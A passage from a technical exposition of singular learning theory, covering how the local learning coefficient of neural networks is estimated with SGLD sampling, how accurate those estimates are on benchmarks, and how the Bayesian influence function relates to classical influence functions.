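In a regular model every minimum has the same coefficient, $d/2$, so the second term does not affect the choice between minima. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, uses $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ as its penalty. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, warn that this can select the wrong model when some candidates are degenerate. For the original toy model,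 the criterion's penalty is $\log n$, while the correct penalty is $\tfrac{3}{4}\log n$.

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new examples exceeds the best possible loss by about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among the best solutions (cited in Furman and Lau, 2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*). With a coefficient of 100 and 10,000 training examples, the excess is about 0.01.

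These results assume independent examples and a loss that equals its power series near each point. They also require a bound on how much the loss differences vary between examples. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy this bound. The results also don't establish whether gradient descent tends to find the same solutions as Bayesian learning.

### Estimating the coefficient

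Computing $V(\varepsilon)$ directly is impossible in a large network, but the average loss of nearby parameters contains the same information. Write $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ for the excess loss. By the same argument as before, with $n\beta$ in place of $n$,

$$Z(\beta) = \int_B e^{-n\beta K(w)}\,dw \approx C\,(n\beta)^{-\lambda}.$$

Elliott and Murfet give a standard identity from physics, that the average energy of a system is minus the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$. Here the energy is $nK$, and $-\log Z$ is $\lambda\log(n\beta)$ plus a constant. The average of $nK$ is therefore $\lambda/\beta$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

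$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

Lau and colleagues take the average $\mathbb{E}$ over the local posterior, whose Gaussian term replaces the hard edge of the ball.

We can check the estimator exactly when the excess loss is $w^k$ with $k$ even and there is no Gaussian term. The function $w\,e^{-n\beta w^k}$ tends to zero as $w \to \pm\infty$, so its derivative integrates to zero. This gives $1 - k\,n\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w^k] = 0$, so $\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w^k] = 1/k$. The estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for $w^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ for $w^4$, whatever the value of $n\beta$.

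The logarithmic factor makes the learning coefficient of $u^2v^2$ harder to estimate. On the square used above, the formula gives 0.35 at $n\beta = 100$ and 0.41 at $n\beta = 10{,}000$, so it approaches the true value of 0.5 very slowly. Even perfect sampling can therefore give an underestimate when the multiplicity is above one.

Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000 for a million examples. Watanabe proved that with this choice, the estimator's bias vanishes as $n$ grows if sampling stays inside a bounded region. The Gaussian term does not bound the region, but Lau and colleagues conjecture that it leads to the same coefficient for suitable values of $\gamma$.

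The definition also requires $w^*$ to be a minimum. If training has stopped early, nearby parameters can have lower loss than $w^*$, and the estimate can be negative.

### Tests against known values

Mathematicians have derived exact coefficients for only a few kinds of neural network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites exact results for deep linear networks and some three-layer networks. Its own result for three-layer networks with general analytic activation functions is an upper bound.

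A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss surface is degenerate. With two layers of width one and a target of zero, the loss is proportional to $u^2v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two weights. A larger example has ten square layers of width 100 whose product is invertible. Its 100,000 weights affect the loss only through the 10,000 entries of the product, so its LLC is 5,000, while $d/2$ is 50,000.

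Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on hundreds of randomly generated deep linear networks with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters. They drew the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps on small batches of data. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range, both when the researchers started from an exact solution and when they first trained each network by gradient descent.

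These comparisons were less precise than they appear, because the theoretical values were the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, which can be lower than the LLC at the solution being tested. For example, the loss $u^2v^4$ is zero along both axes, but away from the origin the LLC is $\tfrac{1}{4}$ on the $u$ axis and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on the $v$ axis.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by generating solutions for which they could calculate the exact LLC. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter overestimated it at typical solutions, though their estimates varied less. The tests at typical solutions only used networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the exact value takes too much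 computation beyond that. Hitchcock and Hoogland also note that existing convergence proofs for SGLD make assumptions that deep linear networks violate. SGLD's success in these tests therefore has no theoretical explanation yet.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found much larger errors in nonlinear networks. They devised an algorithm that computes the exact coefficient for any polynomial loss in two parameters. They applied it to networks that square their activations and use the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer.

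| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates all used the same sampling settings and are sensitive to this choice. Better settings might reduce the errors, but choosing them is difficult when the true value is unknown. The estimates still rank the five networks correctly, which is enough for many comparisons. The deeper networks have smaller coefficients, even though all five have two parameters.

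Other tests check consistency, not accuracy. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the full data at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two methods agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They also rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within sampling error, though they had to adjust the step sizes by hand to match each rescaling. They caution that success on deep linear networks doesn't establish accuracy on nonlinear ones.

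### Restricting the coefficient to a component or a kind of data

To find the LLC of one component, such as an attention head, hold all the other weights at their trained values and measure volume over the component's own weights. If $w_C$ denotes those weights and $w^*_{\text{rest}}$ the others, the relevant volume is

$$V_C(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Vol}\{\,w_C \text{ near } w_C^* : L(w_C, w^*_{\text{rest}}) - L(w^*) < \varepsilon\,\}.$$

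The exponent of $V_C$ is the weight-restricted LLC. The coefficient can also be restricted to one kind of data, such as computer code, by replacing $L$ with the average loss on those examples. Combining the two restrictions can show how tightly code constrains one attention head.

In the original toy model, the weight $u$ alone has a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $v$ alone has a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{4}$. On examples with $a = 0$, the coefficient of $u$ falls to zero because $u$ no longer affects the prediction. Restricted coefficients can therefore show which data constrain which component.

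The local learning coefficients of a network's components don't always add up to the coefficient of the whole network. Measuring components one at a time can count a shared constraint twice. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, each weight alone has a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and so does the pair. Measuring them separately can also miss a joint constraint entirely. For the loss $u^2v^2$ at the origin, each weight alone has a coefficient of zero, because the loss stays at zero when only one of them moves, but together they have a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

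Restricting the data to a subset creates a different difficulty, because weights that minimize the average loss over all the data need not minimize the loss on the subset. The regression fitted to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$ has a slope of 1.643, but the best slope for the first two points alone is 1. Lowering the slope reduces the loss on those two points, so $w^*$ is not a minimum of that loss and the volume definition doesn't apply. The estimator still produces a number, but it need not be the exponent of any volume.

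Estimates for components of real networks usually can't be compared with exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficients of individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer, but could check only whether repeated estimates agreed. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues could give an exact value if all but two weights were frozen and the loss, as a function of those two, had a suitable polynomial form.

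### What one number can reveal about structure

The estimated LLC can differ between networks with nearly the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how much each step carries over from earlier ones). The training loss fell to about zero in most runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images. The true coefficients are unknown, so Lau and colleagues rely only on comparisons between networks that share an architecture, data and sampling settings. The experiment doesn't show that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy.

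A lower LLC does not always mean that the network computes a simpler function. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data come from $f_1$, the best parameter is $w = 1$ and the LLC is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If they come from $f_2$, the best parameter is $w = 0$, the squared error grows as $w^{16}$, and the LLC is $\tfrac{1}{16}$. The lookup table has the lower coefficient only because of how the model uses its parameter. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think that the coefficient may track simplicity better in real networks, but this remains a conjecture.

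Very different structures can also share a coefficient. Three of the four small losses above have an LLC of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, although one has a single parameter, one has two interchangeable parameters, and one has two parameters that matter only together. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a subtler example from polynomial networks. The functions that such a network can compute form a geometric shape, which can have singular points such as corners or crossings. At some of these points, the coefficient is half the number of parameters that remain after subtracting the network's symmetries, rather than the lower value one would expect, so it does not reveal the singularity.

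Bushnaq and colleagues also object that the LLC counts two settings of the weights with the same average loss as part of the same flat region, even when they make different predictions. They propose replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. Like the first term of the PBRF, this loss has its minimum at $w^*$ no matter how early training stopped, so the LLC is still defined there.

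They also question taking the limit of zero excess loss, since a trained network contains noise that doesn't need explaining. For example, the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with $c = 0.1$ has an LLC of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, because the quadratic term dominates near zero. But for excess losses well above 0.0001, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks as though the coefficient were $\tfrac{1}{4}$. Even with perfect sampling, the estimator gives a value near $\tfrac{1}{4}$ when $n\beta$ is far below 10,000 and near $\tfrac{1}{2}$ when it is far above. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the exponent at a chosen level of excess loss and taking twice its value as the network's effective number of parameters. How to choose that level is an open problem. When comparing networks trained with different random seeds, they suggest using the variation between seeds as a guide.

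## Sampling the neighbourhood of a trained network

The LLC estimator requires the average loss over the local posterior. No formula gives that average for a large network, so researchers estimate it from hundreds or thousands of nearby settings of the weights. They usually draw these settings with SGLD, where each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

### The algorithm

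SGLD starts at the trained parameters $w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, multiplied by $n\beta$, and it pushes the weights towards lower loss. The second pulls them back towards $w^*$, more strongly the further they have strayed. The last term adds random noise, with $\xi_t$ holding an independent standard normal number for each weight.

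Without the noise, the weights would settle where the push and the pull balance, but the noise keeps them wandering around $w^*$. If the steps were infinitesimally small and every gradient used all the data, the share of time the weights spent in any region would approach that region's probability under the local posterior.

To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start at $w^*$ and run the update for thousands of steps. One such run is called a chain.
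2. At each step, record the loss on the current batch. The gradient calculation already produces this number, so recording it costs nothing.
3. Discard the burn-in, the early part of the chain in which the loss is still climbing from its value at $w^*$. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90%.
4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

Running several chains shows how much the estimate varies. To estimate a covariance, researchers also record the loss on each example of interest and the value of each observable at every draw. To study one component, they update only its weights.

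Multiplying by $n\beta$ in the last step magnifies errors. At $n\beta = 72{,}000$, the usual value for a million examples, an error of 0.001 in either average loss changes the estimate by 72.

### The settings that define the measurement

The inverse temperature $n\beta$ and the localization strength $\gamma$ appear in the formula for the local posterior, so changing them changes the quantity that the chain estimates. The step size, batch size and chain length are not part of that formula and ideally affect only the accuracy of the estimate.

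A quadratic loss shows what $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ do. In a direction with curvature $m$, the excess loss at distance $x$ from $w^*$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}mx^2$. The local posterior along that direction is a normal distribution with variance $1/(n\beta m + \gamma)$, so the direction adds

$$n\beta\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}m\cdot\frac{1}{n\beta m+\gamma} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta m}{n\beta m + \gamma}$$

to the LLC estimate. With $n\beta = 1000$ and $\gamma = 100$, a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.45 and one with curvature 0.01 adds 0.045, although each adds exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to the true coefficient. A direction counts for half its true value when its curvature equals $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which is 0.1 here, and much flatter directions barely register.

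The choice of $\gamma$ can even change which of two networks looks more complex. Suppose one network has a single curved direction, with curvature 1, and another has five, each with curvature 0.01. At $\gamma = 100$ their estimates are 0.45 and 0.23. At $\gamma = 1$ they are 0.50 and 2.27, which are closer to the true coefficients of 0.5 and 2.5.

A strong Gaussian pull can make the estimate miss a degenerate direction entirely. The loss $w^{20}$ has an LLC of 0.05, but with $n\beta = 1000$ it hardly affects the posterior until $|w|$ reaches about 0.7. At $\gamma = 100$, the Gaussian term usually keeps $w$ within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero, so the estimate is practically zero. This may have contributed to the large underestimates that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found in their deeper nonlinear networks.

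### Finite steps, noisy gradients and slow chains

SGLD takes finite steps, so it samples a slightly different distribution from the one intended. Some older algorithms correct for this by calculating a probability of accepting each proposed step. SGLD omits the correction because it requires a lot of computation or is ineffective when the gradients come from small batches.

In the quadratic example, write $k = n\beta m + \gamma$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta k/2$ and adds noise with variance $\eta$, so the variance of $x$ settles at

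$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta k/4}.$$

The first factor is the correct variance and the second is the error. For curvature 1 and the settings above, $k$ is 1,100. A step size of 0.0001 makes the variance 3% too large, and a step size of 0.001 makes it 38% too large. The chain diverges at step sizes above about 0.0036. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

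Small batches add noise of their own. If the gradients of individual examples have variance $\sigma^2$ along a direction, a batch of $B$ examples increases the noise in each step by a fraction $\eta(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/(4B)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a step size of 0.0001, the increase is 5% for a batch of 500 and 50% for a batch of 50. The LLC estimate rises by the same fraction. Smaller steps reduce both this error and the one from finite step size.

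However, a chain with small steps is slow to become nearly independent of its starting point, taking roughly $2/(\eta k)$ steps. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues used a step size of $2\times10^{-7}$, $\gamma = 1$ and chains of up to 3,000 steps. Along an exactly flat direction, such a chain would need about ten million steps to become nearly independent of its start. In 3,000 steps it moves only about 0.024, while the local posterior has a standard deviation of 1.

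Gently curved directions cause the problem here. Exactly flat ones do no harm, because moving along them doesn't change the loss. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a direction with curvature 0.1 reaches only about 22% of its final variance by step 2,700, when recording starts in the longest of these chains. It therefore adds much less to the estimate than the formula predicts. In runs like these, the samples stay near $w^*$ in flat directions mainly because of the chain length, so a setting that should affect only the estimate's accuracy also affects what is being estimated. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the question of which region a chain effectively explores as central to explaining why these samplers work.

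Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the recorded loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a serious underestimate. A flat loss trace is still imperfect evidence that the chain is long enough, because the contribution of the steep directions can hide a slow rise from the other directions.

Degenerate surfaces also explain why the standard convergence proofs fail. Those proofs assume a limit on how quickly the gradient grows with distance. For the loss $w^4$, the gradient grows as the cube of the distance, so beyond a certain point each step overshoots by more than the last. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient exceeds the limit whenever there is more than one layer.

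For $w^4$ with $n\beta = 1000$ and a step size of 0.0001, the overshooting begins at a distance of about 3.2 from the minimum, while a typical sample lies about 0.13 from it. A chain of realistic length will therefore almost never get far enough to diverge. This may be why sampling near $w^*$ works even though the general theory predicts that it will fail.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The estimator subtracts the loss at $w^*$ from the chain's average loss, so it is negative when the average is lower. This happens in the earlier toy model $ua + v^2b$ when $y$ is a quarter of $b$ plus noise and training stops at $u = 0$ and $v = 0.1$. With $n\beta = 1000$ and $\gamma = 100$, the pull toward $w^*$ is too weak to keep $v$ near 0.1. Most of the local posterior lies near $v = 0.46$, close to the minimum at 0.5, and the estimate is about −27.

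Raising $\gamma$ to 10,000 holds $v$ near 0.1 and reduces its contribution to −0.27, but the steep direction $u$ adds only 0.045 instead of 0.45. Lau and colleagues describe the same trade-off in real networks, where too large a $\gamma$ overwhelms the signal from the data. Smaller steps or shorter chains can also remove negative estimates, but the chain may stop before it has explored the surface. For difficult cases, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size gradually and lengthening the chain to compensate.

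A positive estimate does not show that $w^*$ is a minimum. If the toy model had a hundred directions like $u$, they would add 45 at the original settings, giving a plausible-looking total of 18.

### The posterior on a sample and the posterior in the theory

The definition of the LLC uses the population loss, but SGLD can only use the loss on a finite sample, whose minimum is in a slightly different place. Suppose a one-parameter model estimates the mean of data with variance one. With a million examples, the minimum of the sample loss is typically about 0.001 from the population minimum. At $\beta = 1$ the posterior's standard deviation is also 0.001, so the displacement is as large as the posterior's width. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ the standard deviation is 0.0037, so the same displacement matters much less.

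Elliott and Murfet report a theorem, from a companion paper, that applies to this example. As the sample grows, if $n\beta$ goes to infinity and $\beta$ goes to zero, covariances between losses under the sample posterior converge to those under the population posterior. The choice $\beta = 1/\log n$ satisfies both conditions. The theorem covers only exact posterior averages, not the errors of SGLD. They also point out that the theory treats $w^*$ as a minimum of the population loss, while a trained checkpoint is only roughly a minimum of either the population loss or the sample loss.

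The population posterior is useful because a data source can change continuously, whereas a fixed sample can only have its examples reweighted. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer trained on random grids in which occupied squares form a path from bottom to top. One number controls how densely the squares are filled. They define their measurement as a response to a small change in that number, and this definition requires the population posterior. Since they can generate new grids at any density, only computing power limits their sample size.

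In reinforcement learning, the data also depend on the weights, because the network's actions affect what it observes. Episodes recorded with one set of weights therefore give the wrong average score for any other. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in its version of the posterior. It multiplies each episode's score by the ratio of the episode's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced it.

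### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks, using solutions with known local learning coefficients. They built each solution from matrices of zeros and ones, whose ranks determine the coefficient. They then applied random invertible changes of basis, which make the weights more realistic without changing the coefficient.

The benchmark covers typical solutions and the most degenerate ones, which lie where many branches of the set of solutions meet. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the most degenerate solutions in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 for typical solutions. Each estimate used one chain of 50,000 steps with $\gamma = 1$ and a million examples, and discarded the first 90% of the chain.

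| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Small networks | Larger networks, most degenerate solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | – | Accurate at typical solutions, too low at the most degenerate | Average error near zero only at step sizes where many runs diverge |
| RMSPropSGLD | Scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients | Too high at typical solutions, little bias at the most degenerate | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
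| AdamSGLD | Adapts its steps in a similar way to the Adam optimizer | Same pattern as RMSPropSGLD | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| SGHMC | Adds momentum | Accurate at both kinds of solution | Less accurate and more variable than the adaptive samplers |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum, with friction that adjusts to the noise | Accurate at both kinds of solution | Less accurate and more variable than the adaptive samplers |

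Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters. AdamSGLD gets worse more gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss trace.

They found a similar advantage with the attention heads of their four-layer transformer, where RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training and SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no valid number, while SGLD sometimes returned a plausible but wrong one.

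The samplers' ranking is less settled than the recommendation suggests. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in small networks. The adaptive samplers' advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters than at 10 million, and it was smaller at 100 million. Nobody knows how the samplers rank at typical solutions in large networks. For the small networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland also chose each sampler's step size by its average accuracy, which is impossible when the true answer is unknown.

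Deep linear networks also lack some forms of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the learning coefficients of these networks always equal half the number of independent constraints on the weights near the solution. The benchmark therefore cannot test values that are not multiples of one half, such as 0.024, on which SGLD did badly in the nonlinear networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues.

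### Choosing settings and comparing networks

Lau and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each size of deep linear network. They lowered the step size from $5\times10^{-7}$ for networks of about a thousand parameters to $2\times10^{-8}$ for those of 10 million or more, and lengthened the chains from 10,000 steps to 50,000. They kept $\gamma$ at 1 throughout.

To check the step size, they recommend calculating the acceptance probability that a corrected sampler would use, for perhaps one step in twenty, without rejecting any steps. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They say to increase the step size when the average is below this range, but this appears to be a slip, because they treat low acceptance as a sign of numerical error, which larger steps make worse.

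For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues did one calibration run for each group of experiments and used the same settings for every checkpoint in the group. This keeps $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ the same across the comparison, but one step size may not suit every checkpoint. Acceptance probabilities varied considerably among deep linear networks sampled with the same settings. Some ResNet18 chains diverged or gave negative estimates. Lau and colleagues removed these chains by hand and report that there were too few to change the curves.

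Comparisons between checkpoints of one network, or between networks with the same architecture and data, are more reliable than absolute values. In the larger deep linear networks, the adaptive samplers ranked pairs of solutions correctly even at some step sizes too small for accurate estimates. A ranking may still change with $\gamma$ or $n\beta$, as in the example of the two networks with one and five curved directions. In the quadratic approximation, the ranking stays the same at every setting if the curvatures of one network, sorted from largest to smallest, are all at least as large as the corresponding curvatures of the other. Researchers can rarely check this in a large network, but they can repeat the comparison with several values of $\gamma$ and $n\beta$.

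Networks whose weights differ in scale are harder to compare, because the pull towards $w^*$ applies the same $\gamma$ to every weight, whatever its scale. The single ReLU unit from the previous section has a highest curvature of 2 with one setting of its weights and about 100 with another that computes the same function. With $n\beta = 1000$ and $\gamma = 100$, the quadratic formula gives estimates of 0.476 and 0.500 for the two settings, although the true coefficients are equal. The difference is larger at $\gamma = 10{,}000$, where the estimates are 0.083 and 0.455.

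Absolute LLC values need the most caution. The estimates depended on $\gamma$ in a study of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Sampling chains in the language model Pythia-1B left the region where the network's predictions are preserved.

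## The Bayesian influence function, a covariance over nearby parameters

The samples used to estimate the local learning coefficient can also provide influence scores. The classical influence function measures how the minimum of the loss moves as one example gains weight, while the Bayesian influence function (BIF) measures the change in an observable's average over the posterior. This average exists even when the Hessian has no inverse, and its derivative with respect to the example's weight is a covariance that researchers can estimate from recorded losses.

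### The covariance identity

Each example counts once in the total loss $nL(w)$. Let one example $z$ count $1+t$ times, so that $t=-1$ deletes it. This $t$ is $n$ times the earlier $\varepsilon$, which makes the scores here $n$ times smaller than in the classical derivation. The local posterior is then proportional to

$$q_t(w) = \exp\Big\{-\beta\big(nL(w) + t\,\ell_z(w)\big) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big\},$$

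and the average of an observable $\phi$ is a ratio of two integrals:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\phi] = \frac{N(t)}{Z(t)}, \qquad N(t)=\int \phi\,q_t\,dw, \qquad Z(t)=\int q_t\,dw.$$

Differentiating $q_t$ with respect to $t$ multiplies it by $-\beta\ell_z$. If we can differentiate inside the integrals, then

$$N'(t) = -\beta\int \phi\,\ell_z\,q_t\,dw, \qquad Z'(t) = -\beta\int \ell_z\,q_t\,dw.$$

The quotient rule gives

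$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}_t[\phi] = \frac{N'}{Z} - \frac{N}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z'}{Z} = -\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_t[\phi\,\ell_z] - \mathbb{E}_t[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}_t[\ell_z]\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\ell_z$. At $t=0$ we therefore have

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}_t[\phi]\bigg|_{t=0} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_z), \qquad \mathrm{BIF}(z,\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_z).$$

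The derivative and the BIF are equal at $\beta=1$. At any other fixed temperature they differ by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of examples. If $\phi$ is the loss on a query and tends to fall when the loss on $z$ falls, the BIF is negative, so extra weight on $z$ would improve the prediction.

The proof requires the integrals to be finite and the derivative to be exchangeable with the integral. It doesn't require $w^*$ to be a minimum or the loss to have second derivatives, so it covers the median, which the classical derivation ruled out. If the loss is $|x-w|$ and $x$ lies above practically the whole posterior, then $\mathrm{Cov}(w,|x-w|) = -\mathrm{Var}(w)$. The influence on $w$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ however far away $x$ is, which matches Hampel's flat curve for the median.

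### Earlier forms in Bayesian statistics

Physicists know this identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Statisticians reached it through Bayesian robustness, the study of how much a conclusion depends on the prior, the model and individual observations. In *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023), Iba credits the formula to several earlier works, beginning with Gustafson (1996), who differentiated posterior averages with respect to a change in the prior. *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis* (2015) takes the same approach and expresses the derivative in terms of a posterior covariance. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan extended the idea to other model settings in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2017).

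In *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023), Giordano and Broderick used the covariances to estimate how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. One of their examples is a 2016 US presidential election forecast, which would have changed somewhat if the pollsters had reached other people. The covariances come from a single set of posterior samples, so this method is faster than repeating the analysis on many resampled data sets.

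Their proof that the variance estimate is consistent assumes a fixed number of parameters and a posterior that becomes normal as data accumulate. They argue that the estimate is generally inconsistent when the number of parameters grows with the data, although it can still be useful. Large neural networks are far from meeting the proof's conditions. The covariance identity still holds for them, but these results don't show that the scores predict the effect of a new sample of data.

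Statisticians have also compared the covariances with actual deletions. In *PosCoSeA*, Ohkubo and Iba (2026) simulated data sets of 50, 100 and 200 observations that varied more than their model allowed. They removed the observations one at a time, resampling the posterior each time. In a representative data set of each size, the changes predicted from the covariances correlated strongly with the actual changes. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) gives a similar derivative for the posterior standard deviation, for cases where an observation affects the uncertainty more than the estimate.

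Kreer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) applied the idea to single checkpoints of large networks by using SGLD to estimate the covariance over the local posterior.

### The limit to the classical formula

Suppose that $w^*$ is a minimum with an invertible Hessian. With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred there. The Laplace approximation uses that normal distribution in place of the posterior:

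$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(w^*,\ (n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\big).$$

Near $w^*$, we can also replace $\phi$ and $\ell_z$ by their linear approximations. The covariance of two linear functions is the product of their gradients with the covariance matrix between them, so

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell_z(w^*).$$

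This is the damped classical formula, with damping $\delta = \gamma/(n\beta)$. The factor $1/n$ appears only because we measure the weight in copies of the example. A stronger pull towards $w^*$ has the same effect as more damping, and $\gamma=0$ gives the undamped formula.

Keeping the quadratic terms in $\phi$ and $\ell_z$ adds a correction. If $H_\phi$ and $H_z$ are their Hessians at $w^*$, it is

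$$-\frac{1}{2n^2\beta}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[H_\phi(H+\delta I)^{-1}H_z(H+\delta I)^{-1}\Big].$$

This shrinks relative to the first term in proportion to $1/(n\beta)$. The covariances between linear and quadratic terms are zero because a normal distribution is symmetric.

### The three-point regression again

The regression through $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$ has a slope of $w^*=23/14$. With a flat prior and $\beta=1$, its posterior is exactly normal, with variance $1/14$. Let $d=w-w^*$. The loss on the third point, whose residual is $15/14$, is

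$$\ell_3 = \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{15}{14}-3d\Big)^2 = \text{constant} - \tfrac{45}{14}d + \tfrac92 d^2.$$

When the observable is the slope $w$, the quadratic term doesn't covary with $d$, so the BIF is $\tfrac{45}{14}\times\tfrac{1}{14} = 0.230$, the same as the classical value. Adding a Gaussian term with $\gamma=14$ would halve the variance and reduce the influence to 0.115.

The two methods differ when the observable is the third point's own loss. The classical value is $-(45/14)^2/14 = -0.738$. The BIF is minus the variance of $\ell_3$, which also includes the variance of the quadratic term:

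$$-0.738 - \Big(\tfrac92\Big)^2\cdot\frac{2}{14^2} = -0.738-0.207 = -0.945.$$

The extra 0.207 comes from the posterior narrowing as the point gets more weight. A narrower posterior puts less probability on slopes that fit the point badly, so the average loss would fall even if the centre stayed fixed. At $\beta=10$ the posterior is already much narrower, and the derivative $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}$ is $-0.759$, compared with $-0.740$ at $\beta=100$. More data also shrinks the correction, because its relative size depends on $n\beta$.

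Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a higher-order generalization of the classical formula, but it doesn't necessarily predict the results of retraining better. Refitting the regression produces a single line, and nothing in that line corresponds to the narrowing of the posterior.

The BIF is also a first derivative, so it has the same problem with deletion described earlier. It predicts that removing the third point lowers the average slope by 0.230, but the slope actually falls by 0.643. Iba gives a formula for the second derivative, which uses the average product of three deviations instead of two. Including this second-order term raises the predicted fall to 0.377, which is still far too small for such a high-leverage point.

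### What remains defined without an inverse Hessian

In the toy model $ua+v^2b$, the damped classical formula missed the movement of $v$ when the example $a=0$, $b=1$, $y=1$ gained weight. The posterior average of $v$ misses it too, because $v$ and $-v$ remain equally likely.

The coefficient on $b$, $v^2$, is a better observable. At the minimum it equals $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ when the example's extra weight $\varepsilon$ is positive, and zero when $\varepsilon$ is negative. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $\varepsilon=0$, so it has no derivative there. The posterior average of $v^2$, however, is smooth. With $n\beta=100$ and $\gamma$ small enough to ignore, its slope at $\varepsilon=0$ is about 0.25, and this approaches 0.27 as $n\beta$ grows.

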